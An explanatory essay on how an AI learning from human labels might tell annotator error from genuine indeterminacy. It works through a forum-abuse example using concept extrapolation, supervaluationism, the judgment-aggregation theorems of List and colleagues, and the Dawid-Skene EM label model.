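# When human disagreement means that a question has no determinate answer

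## What it means to call a disputed case undetermined

Many machine-learning systems learn a concept from examples that people, known as annotators, have sorted by hand, such as comments labeled abusive or not abusive. Annotators often disagree, and the usual practice is to take the majority answer and treat the minority as mistaken. Sometimes, though, they still disagree when everyone has been careful, has understood the question and has seen the same facts. In that case, the concept as people use it may not fix a single correct answer, a condition called indeterminacy. A system that learns from people needs some way to tell whether the minority is mistaken or the case is indeterminate, because it has reason to keep asking if there is a mistake but may have reason to stop if there is no determinate answer.

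Suppose an agent has learned from several thousand clear cases which comments on a forum are abusive. Threats and slurs against other members count as abusive, while thanks, factual corrections and ordinary chat do not. A member then posts a long account of how he repaired his own roof, and someone replies, "Brilliant work. Do let us know when you take up surgery." The agent cannot tell whether the reply is abusive, so it asks 20 people. Eleven say yes and nine say no.

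### How the agent got to the question

The agent has plenty of examples, but in its training cases several features always went together: the abusive comments contained hostile words, their writers meant to demean someone, and their targets had good reason to feel hurt. So at least three rules fit everything the agent has seen. The roofing reply is fine if abuse depends on hostile words, and probably abusive if it depends on the writer's intention, while if it depends on the target's hurt, the answer varies with the roofer.

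Let T be the set of training cases and y(x) the label that people gave to case x. Each rule f satisfies f(x) = y(x) for every x in T, but the rules give different values for the new comment. Adding another thousand slurs and thank-you notes to T would not help us choose a rule, because the rules agree on all of those too. Rules that fit the known cases equally well but differ on new ones are rival extrapolations.

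The setting comes from Stuart Armstrong's work on AI safety. In the post *Value extrapolation, concept extrapolation, model splintering*, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman define model splintering as the breakdown of features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world when moving to another. Concept extrapolation remedies this by extending the concept to the new model. When the concept is a value, a goal or a reward function, they call these value splintering and value extrapolation. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue that AI alignment requires concept extrapolation.

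In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong described training images that show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Expression and text match perfectly, so a learner doesn't have to tell them apart. If the learner is then shown smiling faces marked "sad", its reward could be based on either feature. Armstrong's group built a benchmark for this situation, in which the system has to produce several possible interpretations of its reward.

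Sometimes an old concept has one clear successor. According to Armstrong, inertial mass carried over from Newton to relativity in more or less one way. Temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the felt difference between a hot day and a cold one. The older, everyday use of "hot" doesn't determine which of them is the real successor.

If a case were undetermined whenever two rules that fit a person's past behaviour disagreed about it, every new case would be undetermined. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a version of this objection. Suppose a man wants a high bank balance. He may want it high always, or only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Both rules fit everything he has done so far. Armstrong's answer was to ignore such flips unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them. He said that the space of possible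 extrapolations is huge and growing, but the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. He also conceded that deciding which differences are relevant takes human judgement.

That concession explains why the agent asks people. Rules always diverge somewhere, so their divergence is very weak evidence that a case is undetermined. A split among people is better evidence, because it suggests that people would defend at least two of the diverging rules, unless something went wrong in how they were asked.

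An agent's test for a concept can also fail on cases that people agree about. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* (Armstrong, 2023) describes someone who has only ever seen small black dogs, and no other small black things. "Small and black" works perfectly as a test for dogs until the person goes outside and sees black rocks and white poodles. The test then fails, although everyone agrees that the rocks are not dogs. "Contains hostile words" could be an equally poor test. If all 20 people had called the roofing reply abusive, their agreement would have shown that the agent's rule was bad and that the question still had a determinate answer.

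Armstrong adds that the result of extending a concept step by step can depend on the order in which new cases appear. A learner that meets wolves and Saint Bernards early, and comes to count both as dogs, may end up with a category of "dog-wolves" that it would never have reached had it met all the animals at once. The example is a little contrived, but the same problem applies to sarcasm. An agent that first met sarcasm between old friends, and settled on calling it harmless, would judge the roofing reply by a different concept than one that first met sarcasm in a pile-on.

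### Five ways to get eleven against nine

The simplest explanation of the split is annotation error, meaning an answer that the annotator would withdraw on careful review. For example, one of the nine skimmed the reply and took it for sincere praise, and one of the eleven pressed the wrong button. Asking the same people again, or asking more people, can help because random errors tend to cancel out. If two of the eleven slipped, the true count is nine against eleven, so a few errors can reverse a majority this small. But repetition doesn't correct errors that everyone shares. If the screen cuts the reply off after "Brilliant work", the next 20 people will misjudge it in the same way.

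The question may also be ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more distinct readings. "Is this comment abusive?" can mean "does it insult someone?" or "should a moderator remove it?", and a sensible person could answer yes to the first and no to the second. The comment itself can also be read two ways, as a jab at the man or at his roof. Even mundane questions can be ambiguous. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as a question on which people largely agree, but *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which annotators differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Asking 200 more people the same ambiguous question would only measure how many of them read it each way, so the agent needs to replace it with two separate questions.

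Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's answer but never reaches the learning system. Perhaps some of the 20 know that the roofer and the replier have teased each other for years. Perhaps some assume that a yes will get the writer banned. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that the same outfit had the features the code prohibits, apparently because they had the penalty in mind. For the roofing reply, the remedy is again to ask a different question, one that includes the whole thread and says what the label is for. All 20 might then agree.

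Suppose people still disagree after they have all read the thread, understood the question the same way, and made no mistakes. Mockery comes in degrees, and the meaning of "abusive" may not fix a point at which mockery becomes abuse. This is vagueness, the lack of a clear boundary. The standard example is baldness. Varzi (2003) points out in *Vagueness* that neither the concept nor our linguistic practices specify an exact number of hairs that separates bald people from everyone else. With "abusive", unlike "bald", it is also unclear which features count and how to weigh them against each other. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this multidimensionality.

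That entry classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible readings lie very close together. "Taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are both ways of taking "tall", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The difference matters for an agent that asks questions, because a speaker who says "bat" can usually explain which kind they meant, but a speaker who says "abusive" probably had no exact threshold in mind. If asked for one, they will either have no answer or make up a number.

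The last cause is a conflict of values. Two annotators agree on how harsh the reply is and what it was for, but one thinks that anyone who shows off his work in public should put up with some mockery, and the other thinks that a newcomer's dignity matters more. Collecting more answers to the original question will not reconcile them. It might help to ask instead which value this forum should put first, but whoever answers that is making a decision, and it would be odd to say they had discovered what "abusive" meant all along. A single person can also have conflicting values. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gave the example of how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth. He said the question is undefined, with several possible answers, for people who have not sat down to work it out. Someone who does sit down may come away with an answer that did not exist before.

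A real split probably has several causes. Three of the nine might have misread the reply, four might have been thinking of bans, and the other two might draw the line elsewhere.

### Unknown, undetermined, and right for oneself

Hidden context and vagueness can both produce an eleven-to-nine split. If the answer depends on whether the two men are friends, the agent doesn't know the answer, but someone could find out. If the concept is too vague to settle the case, the answer is undetermined, and no further fact about the two men would settle it.

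An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness calls borderline cases "inquiry resistant". No conceptual analysis or measurement will settle whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall, even though everyone knows his height to the centimetre. The current edition gives the example of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, which also remains unsettled when all the facts are known.

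Such cases are rarer than they look. According to the same entry, most borderline cases are unknowable only relative to a particular method. For example, it may be impossible to tell by eye whether a particular boy is obese, but a scale and a tape measure would help. An agent that fails to settle a case by one method, such as asking 20 strangers a yes-or-no question, has therefore learned about the limits of that method and can't yet conclude that the case is undetermined. It also shouldn't expect a sharp boundary around the undetermined cases, because "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own.

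Some philosophers deny that vagueness leaves anything undetermined. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location we do not know. On that view the roofing reply either is abusive or is not, and one side of the 20 is wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the view controversial and favours a mixture of open meaning and ignorance. Supervaluationism gives a precise form to the view that there is no sharp boundary, by counting a sentence as true only if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words exact. The agent cannot find the boundary whether it is unknowable or missing, so the dispute matters less to the agent than one might expect, but it does affect how the agent should interpret its own probabilities. "There is a 55 percent chance that this comment is abusive" makes sense if there is an unknown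 fact about whether the comment is abusive, but otherwise the figure can only describe the annotators.

A third possibility is that people differ and each is right for themselves. Vague words often allow what the Open Encyclopedia calls permissible disagreement. A 16-year-old and a 50-year-old draw the line for "old" in different places, and neither has misunderstood the word. If the agent had asked 20 people "would this reply hurt you?", it would have been asking 20 different questions, and the answers could all be true. Each question has a definite answer once the person is named, so nothing is undetermined.

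If a case is indeterminate, naming the person may not be enough to settle it. The same entry describes an experiment in which people had to say whether an elevator is a vehicle. They disagreed with one another and were also inconsistent with themselves. If the annotators had stable personal standards, we would expect them to disagree with one another but rarely with themselves. Even if each annotator is right by their own standards, the forum must still either keep or delete the reply, and 20 individually correct answers don't determine which it should do.

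### Two opposed defaults

Most people who build labelled datasets do not go through all this for every comment. They start from one of two main assumptions about what a split usually means.

The older assumption, which Fleisig and colleagues call the longstanding paradigm, is that each case has one true label and that annotators report it with some noise. Someone who assumes this takes the majority answer (or a weighted version of it) and records the roofing reply as abusive, or discards the reply because agreement on it is low.

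The opposite assumption is that much of the spread consists of defensible answers. Plank calls this human label variation. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold, and she distinguishes variation from errors such as slips of attention. Someone who works this way keeps both the eleven answers and the nine, either as a proportion of 0.55 or as 20 separate answers with names attached. The broader position that differing answers belong in the data is called data perspectivism.

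Neither default amounts to calling the case undetermined. The first rules out that verdict from the start. The second allows it but does not imply it, since the eleven and the nine may both be defensible only because they answered different questions, each of which may have a definite answer.

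## Supervaluationism: from several verdicts to true, false or neither

To call the roofing reply undetermined, an agent needs a rule that can turn conflicting verdicts into "true", "false" or "neither". The best-known such rule is supervaluationism, which Kit Fine worked out for vague language in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) and Rosanna Keefe defended in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000). Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003) explains its appeal by the problems with its rivals, which seem to require either sharp boundaries that nobody has noticed or a radical revision of logic.

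### Sharpening a vague word

Fine treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. He invents a predicate, "nice", with two rules: a number above 15 is nice, and a number below 13 is not. The rules don't cover 14, so we can't calculate whether it is nice, but we could add a rule for it. The new rule would extend the meaning of "nice" without changing anything the old rules settled.

A precisification is a way of making a vague word exact. It is admissible if it respects everything that the word's meaning already settles. One admissible precisification of "abusive" might count any public ridicule as abusive, and another might count ridicule of a person but not of his work. Every admissible precisification counts a threat as abusive and a plain thank-you as not abusive. On Fine's theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and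 otherwise neither. If some admissible precisifications count the roofing reply as abusive and others don't, "the reply is abusive" is neither true nor false, which is called a truth-value gap.

Fine argues against the simpler approach of adding "indefinite" as a third truth value and writing truth tables for it. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because nothing is both. But "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is equivalent to "the blob is pink", so it is indefinite. Both conjunctions join two indefinite sentences, but only one is false, so no table based only on the values of the parts can get both right. Precisifications can account for the difference, since no way of sharpening the two colour words makes the blob both pink and red.

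Fine calls such logical relations among indefinite sentences penumbral connections. They explain why "the reply is abusive or it is not abusive" is true even of a borderline reply. Wherever we draw the line, one half of the sentence is true, though which half depends on where we draw it.

Penumbral connections can also guide an agent. Suppose a second member writes, "Brilliant work. Do let us know when you take up surgery, so we can leave town." This reply is a little harsher than the original and may be borderline too, but "if the first reply is abusive, so is the second" is true on every admissible precisification. The agent can therefore leave it undetermined whether either reply is abusive and still rule out deleting the milder one while keeping the harsher one.

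Many people resist the idea that an "or" sentence can be true when neither half is true. Fine grants that this is counterintuitive and answers with a case of ambiguity. If John went to the river and not to a financial institution, then "John went to the bank" is true on one meaning and false on the other, but "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both. Supervaluationism treats the old puzzle about baldness similarly. "One more hair never turns a bald man into a man who is not bald" is false, because on every precisification there is some number of hairs at which one more does exactly that. The number differs between precisifications, so it is true that there is a boundary but not true of any particular number that it is the boundary, which is probably the hardest part of the theory to accept.

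Fine adds the operator "definitely", so that "definitely A" is true when A is true on all admissible precisifications. On his account, "the reply is abusive" entails "the reply is definitely abusive", but "the reply is not definitely abusive" does not entail "the reply is not abusive". A moderation system makes the second, invalid inference if it removes whatever it has recorded as abusive and files everything else as harmless. Logicians also dispute whether the first inference is valid. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, distinguishes arguments that preserve truth-on-all-precisifications from arguments that preserve truth on each precisification separately. The inference from "abusive" to "definitely abusive" is valid only in the first sense.

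### Supervaluationism as a voting rule

In the 19th century a New York court had to decide whether whale oil is fish oil. An inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks, and the defendant replied that whales are not fish. Zoology favoured the defendant, but everyday usage favoured the inspector, who won. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Égré and Dietrich, 2026) uses the case to introduce the general problem of how to get one overall assignment of truth values when several perspectives each assign their own to the same sentences.

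They borrow their tools from judgment aggregation, the theory of how a court or committee can combine its members' opinions on connected questions. Let T₁, …, Tₙ be the sets of sentences that are true from each of n perspectives. An aggregation rule combines these sets into one set T of overall truths. Under majority rule, T contains the sentences that are true from more than half of the perspectives. Under supervaluationism, T contains only the sentences that are true from every perspective, so T is the intersection of T₁, …, Tₙ.

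List and colleagues then ask what we might reasonably demand of any such rule, and settle on five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of perspectives, provided each perspective is complete and consistent.
- Consequence-closed truth: if some sentences are true overall, everything that follows from them is also true overall.
- Global unanimity preservation: if all perspectives agree about every sentence, their shared assignment is the overall one.
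- Sentence-wise independence: the overall status of a sentence depends only on how the perspectives judge that sentence, and not on how they judge others.
- Sensitivity: for each perspective there is some situation in which changing it alone would change the result.

Supervaluationism is the only rule that satisfies all five conditions. This is surprising, because none of them refers to gaps, and the unanimity condition applies only in the rare case where nobody disagrees about anything.

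The proof starts from sentence-wise independence, which means that whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which perspectives accept it. A set of perspectives is a winning coalition for a sentence if their acceptance makes it true overall even when every other perspective rejects it. List and colleagues assume that we can negate and join any sentences under discussion. Consequence-closure then implies that the same coalitions win for every sentence.

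Suppose M and M′ are winning coalitions, exactly the members of M accept one sentence, and exactly the members of M′ accept another. Both sentences are true overall, so their conjunction must be too. Only perspectives in both M and M′ accept the conjunction, so the overlap of any two winning coalitions must also win. If there are finitely many perspectives, we can keep taking overlaps until we reach a smallest winning coalition. It has at least one member, because the conditions imply that an empty coalition cannot win. A sentence is then true overall just when every member of this smallest coalition accepts it. A perspective outside it could never affect the result, which would violate sensitivity, so the coalition includes every perspective.

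Majority rule fails at the overlap step. With three perspectives, any two form a majority, but two majorities may share only one perspective, which is not a majority. A table in List and colleagues shows this. The version below uses "the reply is abusive" as their first sentence and "the roofer is a newcomer", which is also vague, as their second.

| | Abusive | Newcomer | Abusive and newcomer | Abusive or not abusive |
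|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective 1 | true | true | true | true |
| Perspective 2 | true | false | false | true |
| Perspective 3 | false | true | false | true |
| Majority | true | true | false | true |
| Perspective 1 alone | true | true | true | true |
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | neither | true |
| Subvaluationism | both | both | both | true |

The majority accepts that the reply is abusive and that its target is a newcomer, but denies that it is abuse of a newcomer, even though each individual perspective is consistent. If the forum has a special rule against abusing newcomers, a system that takes a vote on each label will give contradictory answers about whether the rule applies.

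List and colleagues prove that majority verdicts are consistent if the perspectives can be lined up from left to right so that, for every sentence, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. This is because the majority verdicts then match the perspective in the middle. Baldness might meet this condition if people differ only over how few hairs make someone bald. List and colleagues see no reason to expect such an alignment when several vague words or several sources of disagreement are involved, and even the single word "abusive" has many dimensions.

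### What a yes-or-no answer costs

Many systems do not allow "neither" as a verdict. Suppose we require the overall assignment to be classical, so that each sentence is true or false and never both. List and colleagues show that no rule can meet this requirement along with unrestricted domain, global unanimity preservation, sentence-wise independence and sensitivity. If we drop sensitivity, the only rules left are those in which a single perspective decides whether each sentence is true or false.

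The coalition argument explains why. If gaps are impossible, then however the perspectives are divided into two camps, one camp must win. Let M be the smallest winning coalition, and suppose it has at least two members, one of them Ann. Either Ann alone wins or everyone except Ann wins. In the first case, Ann is a winning coalition smaller than M. In the second, the overlap of that group with M also wins, and this overlap is M without Ann, which is smaller than M. Either way M was not the smallest, so M can have only one member. Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no acceptable voting rule can combine individual preferences over three or more options without a dictator follows from the same result.

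The deciding perspective could be a powerful person or a written policy that fixes one precisification of "abusive". But with a policy, the forum would have chosen where to draw the line, and the other perspectives would have no influence.

The agent could instead give up sentence-wise independence by going through the sentences in some order of priority and taking a majority vote on each, unless earlier results already imply an answer. In the table above, voting first on "abusive" and then on "newcomer" makes both true, so their conjunction must be true. Voting first on the conjunction makes it false. If the agent then votes on "abusive", that comes out true, so "newcomer" must be false even though two of the three perspectives accept it. Both results are consistent, but they depend on the order of the votes.

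A third option keeps "neither" but requires less than unanimity. The majority needed depends on how tightly the sentences are logically connected. Call a set of sentences minimally inconsistent if its members can't all be true, but removing any one of them would make the rest consistent. Let k be the size of the largest such set among the sentences under discussion. List and colleagues show that if a sentence needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the perspectives, the accepted sentences are always consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the perspectives reject any given accepted sentence, so for any k accepted sentences, at least one perspective accepts them all. Since each perspective is consistent, those k sentences must be consistent too.

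Suppose the agent considers only "abusive", "newcomer", their conjunction, their disjunction and the negations of these. Then k is 3, and a sentence needs more than two thirds of the support, or at least 14 of 20. If the agent also considers every other sentence built from "abusive" and "newcomer", k rises to 4 and the minimum to 16 of 20. With n independent sentences and all their combinations, k is 2ⁿ, so with five independent sentences only full agreement among 20 gives the guarantee.

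Such a quota guarantees consistency but not closure under consequence. Suppose 16 of 20 people accept that the reply is abusive, and a different 16 accept that the roofer is a newcomer. Perhaps only 12 people accept both. Under the 16-vote quota, each sentence is then true, but their conjunction is neither true nor false. The agent has not contradicted itself, but it can no longer assume that the conjunction of two accepted sentences is true. Of these supermajority rules, only unanimity preserves this inference.

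### From precisifications to people

The example above treats people as perspectives, which the theorems don't justify. List and colleagues deliberately leave open what perspectives are. Their mathematics applies to 20 annotators just as it does to 20 precisifications, provided the annotators meet its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether unanimity means the same thing in both cases.

A precisification settles every case and never contradicts itself, but people don't reliably do either. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern 2018) defines a vague term, roughly, as one whose use varies both between speakers and within a single speaker. An annotator who says "abusive" today may say "not abusive" next week without having learned anything. A better model of a person than a single precisification is a standpoint, which *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (Bennett and Gomez Alvarez 2023)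 defines as a set of precisifications compatible with a point of view. If the reply is abusive on some precisifications in an annotator's standpoint but not on others, the annotator must still choose one answer on a yes-or-no form, so two people with the same standpoint can give opposite answers.

Annotators also make mistakes. Suppose a comment is clearly abusive and everyone would say so on careful review, but each of 20 annotators independently has a 5 percent chance of answering wrongly. The comment fails the unanimity test if even one of them errs, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With 100 annotators, the probability is more than 99 percent, and an agent that kept asking more people would eventually mark everything undetermined.

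So the agent has to remove errors before it applies the rule. Reducing them isn't enough, because each of 20 annotators would have to slip less than about 0.26 percent of the time to bring the failure rate below 5 percent. Requiring only 16 of the 20 to agree works much better, since it fails only when five or more slip together, which happens in roughly one clear case in 400. But a quota of 16 also discounts four considered objections as if they were slips.

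The same arithmetic applies in the other direction, so a unanimous panel doesn't prove that all the admissible views agree. Suppose 5 percent of the population hold an admissible view on which the reply isn't abusive, and everyone else thinks it is. A random panel of 20 will include nobody from the minority 36 percent of the time, and it will then be unanimous about a case that supervaluationism leaves undetermined.

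Somebody must also decide whose verdicts are admissible. Under a unanimity rule every annotator has a veto, so one person who labels everything harmless can make every threat on the forum undetermined. If we exclude that person, we return to the smallest winning coalition from the proof, whose members decide by unanimity while everyone else is ignored, and logic doesn't determine who belongs to that coalition.

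Fine takes admissibility as primitive in his formal theory, but his penumbral connections suggest a partial test. Someone who calls the milder roofing reply abusive and the harsher one fine, when no difference in context explains this, isn't applying any admissible precisification. The agent can check for such inconsistency without deciding where the line should be. The check doesn't rule out someone whose line is coherent but absurd, such as an annotator for whom only death threats count. Excluding that annotator requires a judgement about what "abusive" means on this forum, and whoever makes that judgement will partly determine which cases count as undetermined.

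### Rival theories

The single deciding perspective has a counterpart in Williamson's epistemicism, which holds that exactly one of the seemingly admissible precisifications has the hidden sharp boundary. List and colleagues note that this fits well with their result about classical truth, which guarantees that a decisive perspective exists without identifying it. The fit is less exact if there are infinitely many perspectives, because non-dictatorial rules then become possible, although nobody can construct one explicitly.

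Epistemicism keeps classical logic, so a true "or" sentence always has at least one true half. But it is hard to explain what could have fixed the boundary. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, compare epistemicism to arguing that because a newborn will eventually have a name, there must already be a correct name for the parents to give. Halpern rejects Williamson's premise that two people with the same physical measurements must be either both thin or both not thin, because on Halpern's account thinness depends partly on who is judging.

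Splits among annotators can't refute epistemicism, however. Halpern works through a model in which a sharp threshold for "tall" exists and observers estimate heights imperfectly. Suppose the threshold is 180 cm, each estimate can be off by up to 2 cm, and observers call a man tall only if every height compatible with their estimate is at least 180 cm. Then a man must be at least 184 cm for everyone to reliably call him tall. At 182 cm, some observers will call him tall and others won't, although he is tall in the model. So a hidden boundary combined with imprecise perception also produces a range of cases on which people disagree, and their answers alone can't rule out such a boundary.

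Theories of degrees replace true and false with a scale from 0 to 1, so eleven votes out of 20 could be read as "abusive to degree 0.55". Halpern points out that such a claim is precise, which is odd for an account of vagueness, and that we need to know where the number comes from. He suggests using the share of agents who accept the sentence. But shares don't combine as standard fuzzy logic requires. That logic gives a conjunction the lower of its parts' degrees, so "abusive and not abusive" would get 0.45, even though no consistent annotator would accept it. Fine's blob raises the same problem for degrees as for a third truth value. Fine also doubts that degrees make sense for words with many dimensions, such as "chair" and "game".

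Strong Kleene logic has the third value but does not preserve penumbral connections. An "or" sentence is true if at least one half is true, false if both halves are false, and otherwise neither. For a borderline reply, "The reply is abusive or not abusive" is therefore neither true nor false, which some philosophers think is the right result. Strong Kleene logic is also easier for a machine to use, because the machine could store one value for each simple sentence and calculate the rest, whereas under supervaluationism it has to keep track of the precisifications. But the agent could no longer assert the comparison between the two roofing replies, because "If the first is abusive, so is the second" has two indefinite parts and would be indefinite as well. For an agent that has to treat similar comments consistently, that seems a lot to lose for simpler bookkeeping.

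Subvaluationism counts a sentence as true if it is true from at least one perspective. "The roofing reply is abusive" and "the roofing reply is not abusive" are then both true, but "the reply is both abusive and not abusive" is still false because it is not true from any single perspective. List and colleagues show that subvaluationism is the only rule that satisfies a mirror image of their five conditions, which replaces consequence-closure with a matching constraint on sentences that are not true. Fine thinks the dispute between gaps (sentences that are neither true nor false) and gluts (sentences that are both) may be purely verbal, since we can translate one into the other, but he prefers gaps because they fit our ordinary notion of assertion. Under either rule, a single mistaken verdict is enough to create a gap or a glut in a clear case. Subvaluationism would not have helped the New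 York court either, because the court still had to decide who would pay the $75.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov have a different objection to supervaluationism. They agree that the choice of line is arbitrary and that looking at all possible lines is the right way to find what holds under every one, but they see no reason to be interested only in that. A forum that has to publish a rule next week may care more about what follows from the line it is about to adopt. This seems right, but knowing what holds under every line is still useful, because if a comment gets the same verdict under all of them, the forum knows that the new rule can't affect it.

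### When the question is moral

People's usage plausibly determines what counts as "abusive". Moral realists think that "wrong" is different, because some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. They can object to an agent that marks a moral question undetermined because people disagree about it, since the disagreement may show only that some people are mistaken. For example, people disagreed for centuries about whether the Earth moves, although it was moving the whole time.

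The objection bears on an example in List and colleagues, who suggest that moral truth may be indeterminate in trolley problems, imagined cases in which sacrificing one person would save several. Theories that judge acts by their consequences and theories based on duties give different verdicts in these cases, while practically all of them agree that we must not torture babies. A realist can reply that these theories aren't precisifications. A consequentialist thinks that a defender of strict duties has answered the same question wrongly, whereas someone who draws the line for "bald" at one number of hairs needn't think that a person who draws it at another is mistaken.

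A realist will also question whether unanimity settles a question. List and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could plausibly give up global unanimity preservation. But if the perspectives are people's and the subject is moral truth, a realist would drop this condition first, because whole societies have agreed on moral views we now find appalling.

Supervaluationists can concede a good deal of this. They infer a gap from several admissible precisifications, never from disagreement alone. Disagreement is at most evidence that more than one precisification is admissible, and it is weak evidence until we have excluded error, ambiguity and missing context. They can add that realism doesn't guarantee an answer to every moral question. Someone can believe that mountains exist independently of us and still think that nothing determines exactly where a mountain begins. Similarly, there might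 be a fact about whether torturing babies is wrong but none about the right choice in some trolley problems.

Wrongly calling a question indeterminate can stop people from looking for its answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness gives the example of where a snake's tail begins, which has an answer (where the rib cage ends) even though it sounds like a question without one. According to the same entry, many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded that appeals to meaning should never close an inquiry. The entry's objection is that nobody pursues all the inquiries Scheffler would keep open.

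The realist is right that a split in people's answers doesn't show there is no moral fact, but hasn't shown that there always is one. The agent can therefore make a weaker claim about moral questions than about whether "abusive" applies. It can record that the answers it has collected don't determine a verdict and leave open whether something else does.

### The blurred edge of "undetermined"

Supervaluationism sorts comments into three groups, but Fine saw that the boundaries between them are also vague, which is called higher-order vagueness. If Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man and James has slightly fewer hairs than Herbert, James may be a borderline case of a borderline case. On the forum, a third member might write, "Looks watertight, more or less." It is unclear whether that comment is clearly harmless or undetermined. The vagueness comes from the word "admissible", since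 we have no exact rule for which ways of sharpening "abusive" respect its meaning.

Fine's formal answer is to choose a set of admissible precisifications, then a set of such sets, and so on. Either the process stops at some level where everything is exact, or it is vague which precisifications are admissible. He finds neither option fully convincing and remarks that we lack intuitions beyond the second or third level. He later abandoned supervaluationism for a theory that treats vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases, not of any single one. If that is correct, an agent should look for indeterminacy in a series of comments running from friendly teasing to cruelty, and be wary of attributing it to one reply.

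The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports that some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists, pointing out that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that we avoid repeating the word because it is confusing, and that "borderline" behaves like any other vague word. Diana Raffman adds evidence that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that nobody ever has to call a case borderline. An agent that asks its annotators whether the roofing reply is a borderline case could therefore find them divided again, with no one wrong.

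Halpern thinks that stacking "definitely" on "definitely" is the wrong approach, and asks instead when a person would report that something is definitely red. The advantage is that an agent can put this question to people, but their reports will vary too.

Probabilities avoid the regress, as Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov illustrate with coins. If someone hands you either a two-headed or a two-tailed coin, each with probability one half, your chance of heads on a single toss is the same as with a fair coin. A probability of probabilities always reduces to an ordinary probability, so an agent that only has to predict the next annotator's answer needs no second level. The problem returns when the agent has to sort comments into abusive, harmless and undetermined, because that requires two cut-offs on the probability scale. It might call a comment abusive if at least 95 percent of careful annotators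 would say so, but the meaning of "abusive" gives no reason to choose 95 percent over 94.

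## What a count of answers can and cannot show

An agent can use a cut-off such as "95 percent of careful annotators" only if it can tell who is careful, and it has no answer key to check them against. People who compile patient records face the same problem when observers disagree about a patient. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patient's true response. Their model is still a standard way to turn conflicting answers into labels.

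### Estimating the hidden labels

The model assumes that each case has one true label, which nobody observes. Each label has a prevalence, the share of cases it is true of. Each annotator has an error table, which gives the probability of every possible answer for every possible true label. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment is abusive, two numbers determine the table: how often the annotator says yes to an abusive comment, and how often to a harmless one.

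If we knew the true labels, we could fill in the tables by counting. If we knew the tables, we could calculate how probable each label is. We know neither, so the procedure alternates between them:

1. Guess the labels, for example by giving each comment a probability equal to its share of yes votes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate the prevalences and the error tables from them.
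3. Treat the prevalences and tables as correct and recalculate the probability of each label for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that case i has label k is proportional to π(k) × θ₁(k, a₁) × θ₂(k, a₂) × …, where π(k) is the prevalence of k, aₘ is annotator m's answer, and θₘ(k, aₘ) is how often m gives that answer when the true label is k.

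Suppose the current guesses imply that 40 of 100 comments are abusive. Ann said yes to 36 of those 40 and to 6 of the other 60, so her rates of saying yes are 90 percent for abusive comments and 10 percent for the rest. Bob said yes to 24 of the 40 and 24 of the 60, so his rates are 60 and 40 percent. If only these two have judged a comment, and Ann said yes and Bob said no, the odds that it is abusive are (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1. A majority vote would be tied, but this calculation gives Ann's answer more weight because her answers are more informative than Bob's.

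Under a unanimity rule, an annotator who labels every comment harmless can veto any finding of abuse. They lose that veto when labels are weighed as evidence. They would label the comment harmless whether or not it was abusive, so their label doesn't change the odds that it is.

### Why the model always finds an answer

The probabilities in step 3 must add up to 1 across the available labels, so none is left for "neither". Suppose each of the 20 annotators who judged the roofing reply is right 80 percent of the time, and abusive and harmless comments are equally common. The nine no votes cancel nine of the eleven yes votes. Each of the two remaining yes votes multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds that the reply is abusive are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. If the agent asks 200 people and they split 110 to 90, 20 yes votes remain and the odds exceed a trillion to one, although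 the share of yes answers is still 55 percent.

Two hundred annotators with 80 percent accuracy should produce about 160 yes votes for an abusive comment and about 40 for a harmless one. A count of 110 is very improbable either way, so something has clearly gone wrong. But the calculation only compares the two labels with each other, so it can't show that neither fits. An exact tie would give even odds, which on this model means that we don't know which label is true.

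People usually keep the most probable label. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this with the answers of two language models that classified code comments, using 400 human annotations to set the starting values. It also recorded a confidence margin for each label, but that margin can be large even when people are evenly split on a case.

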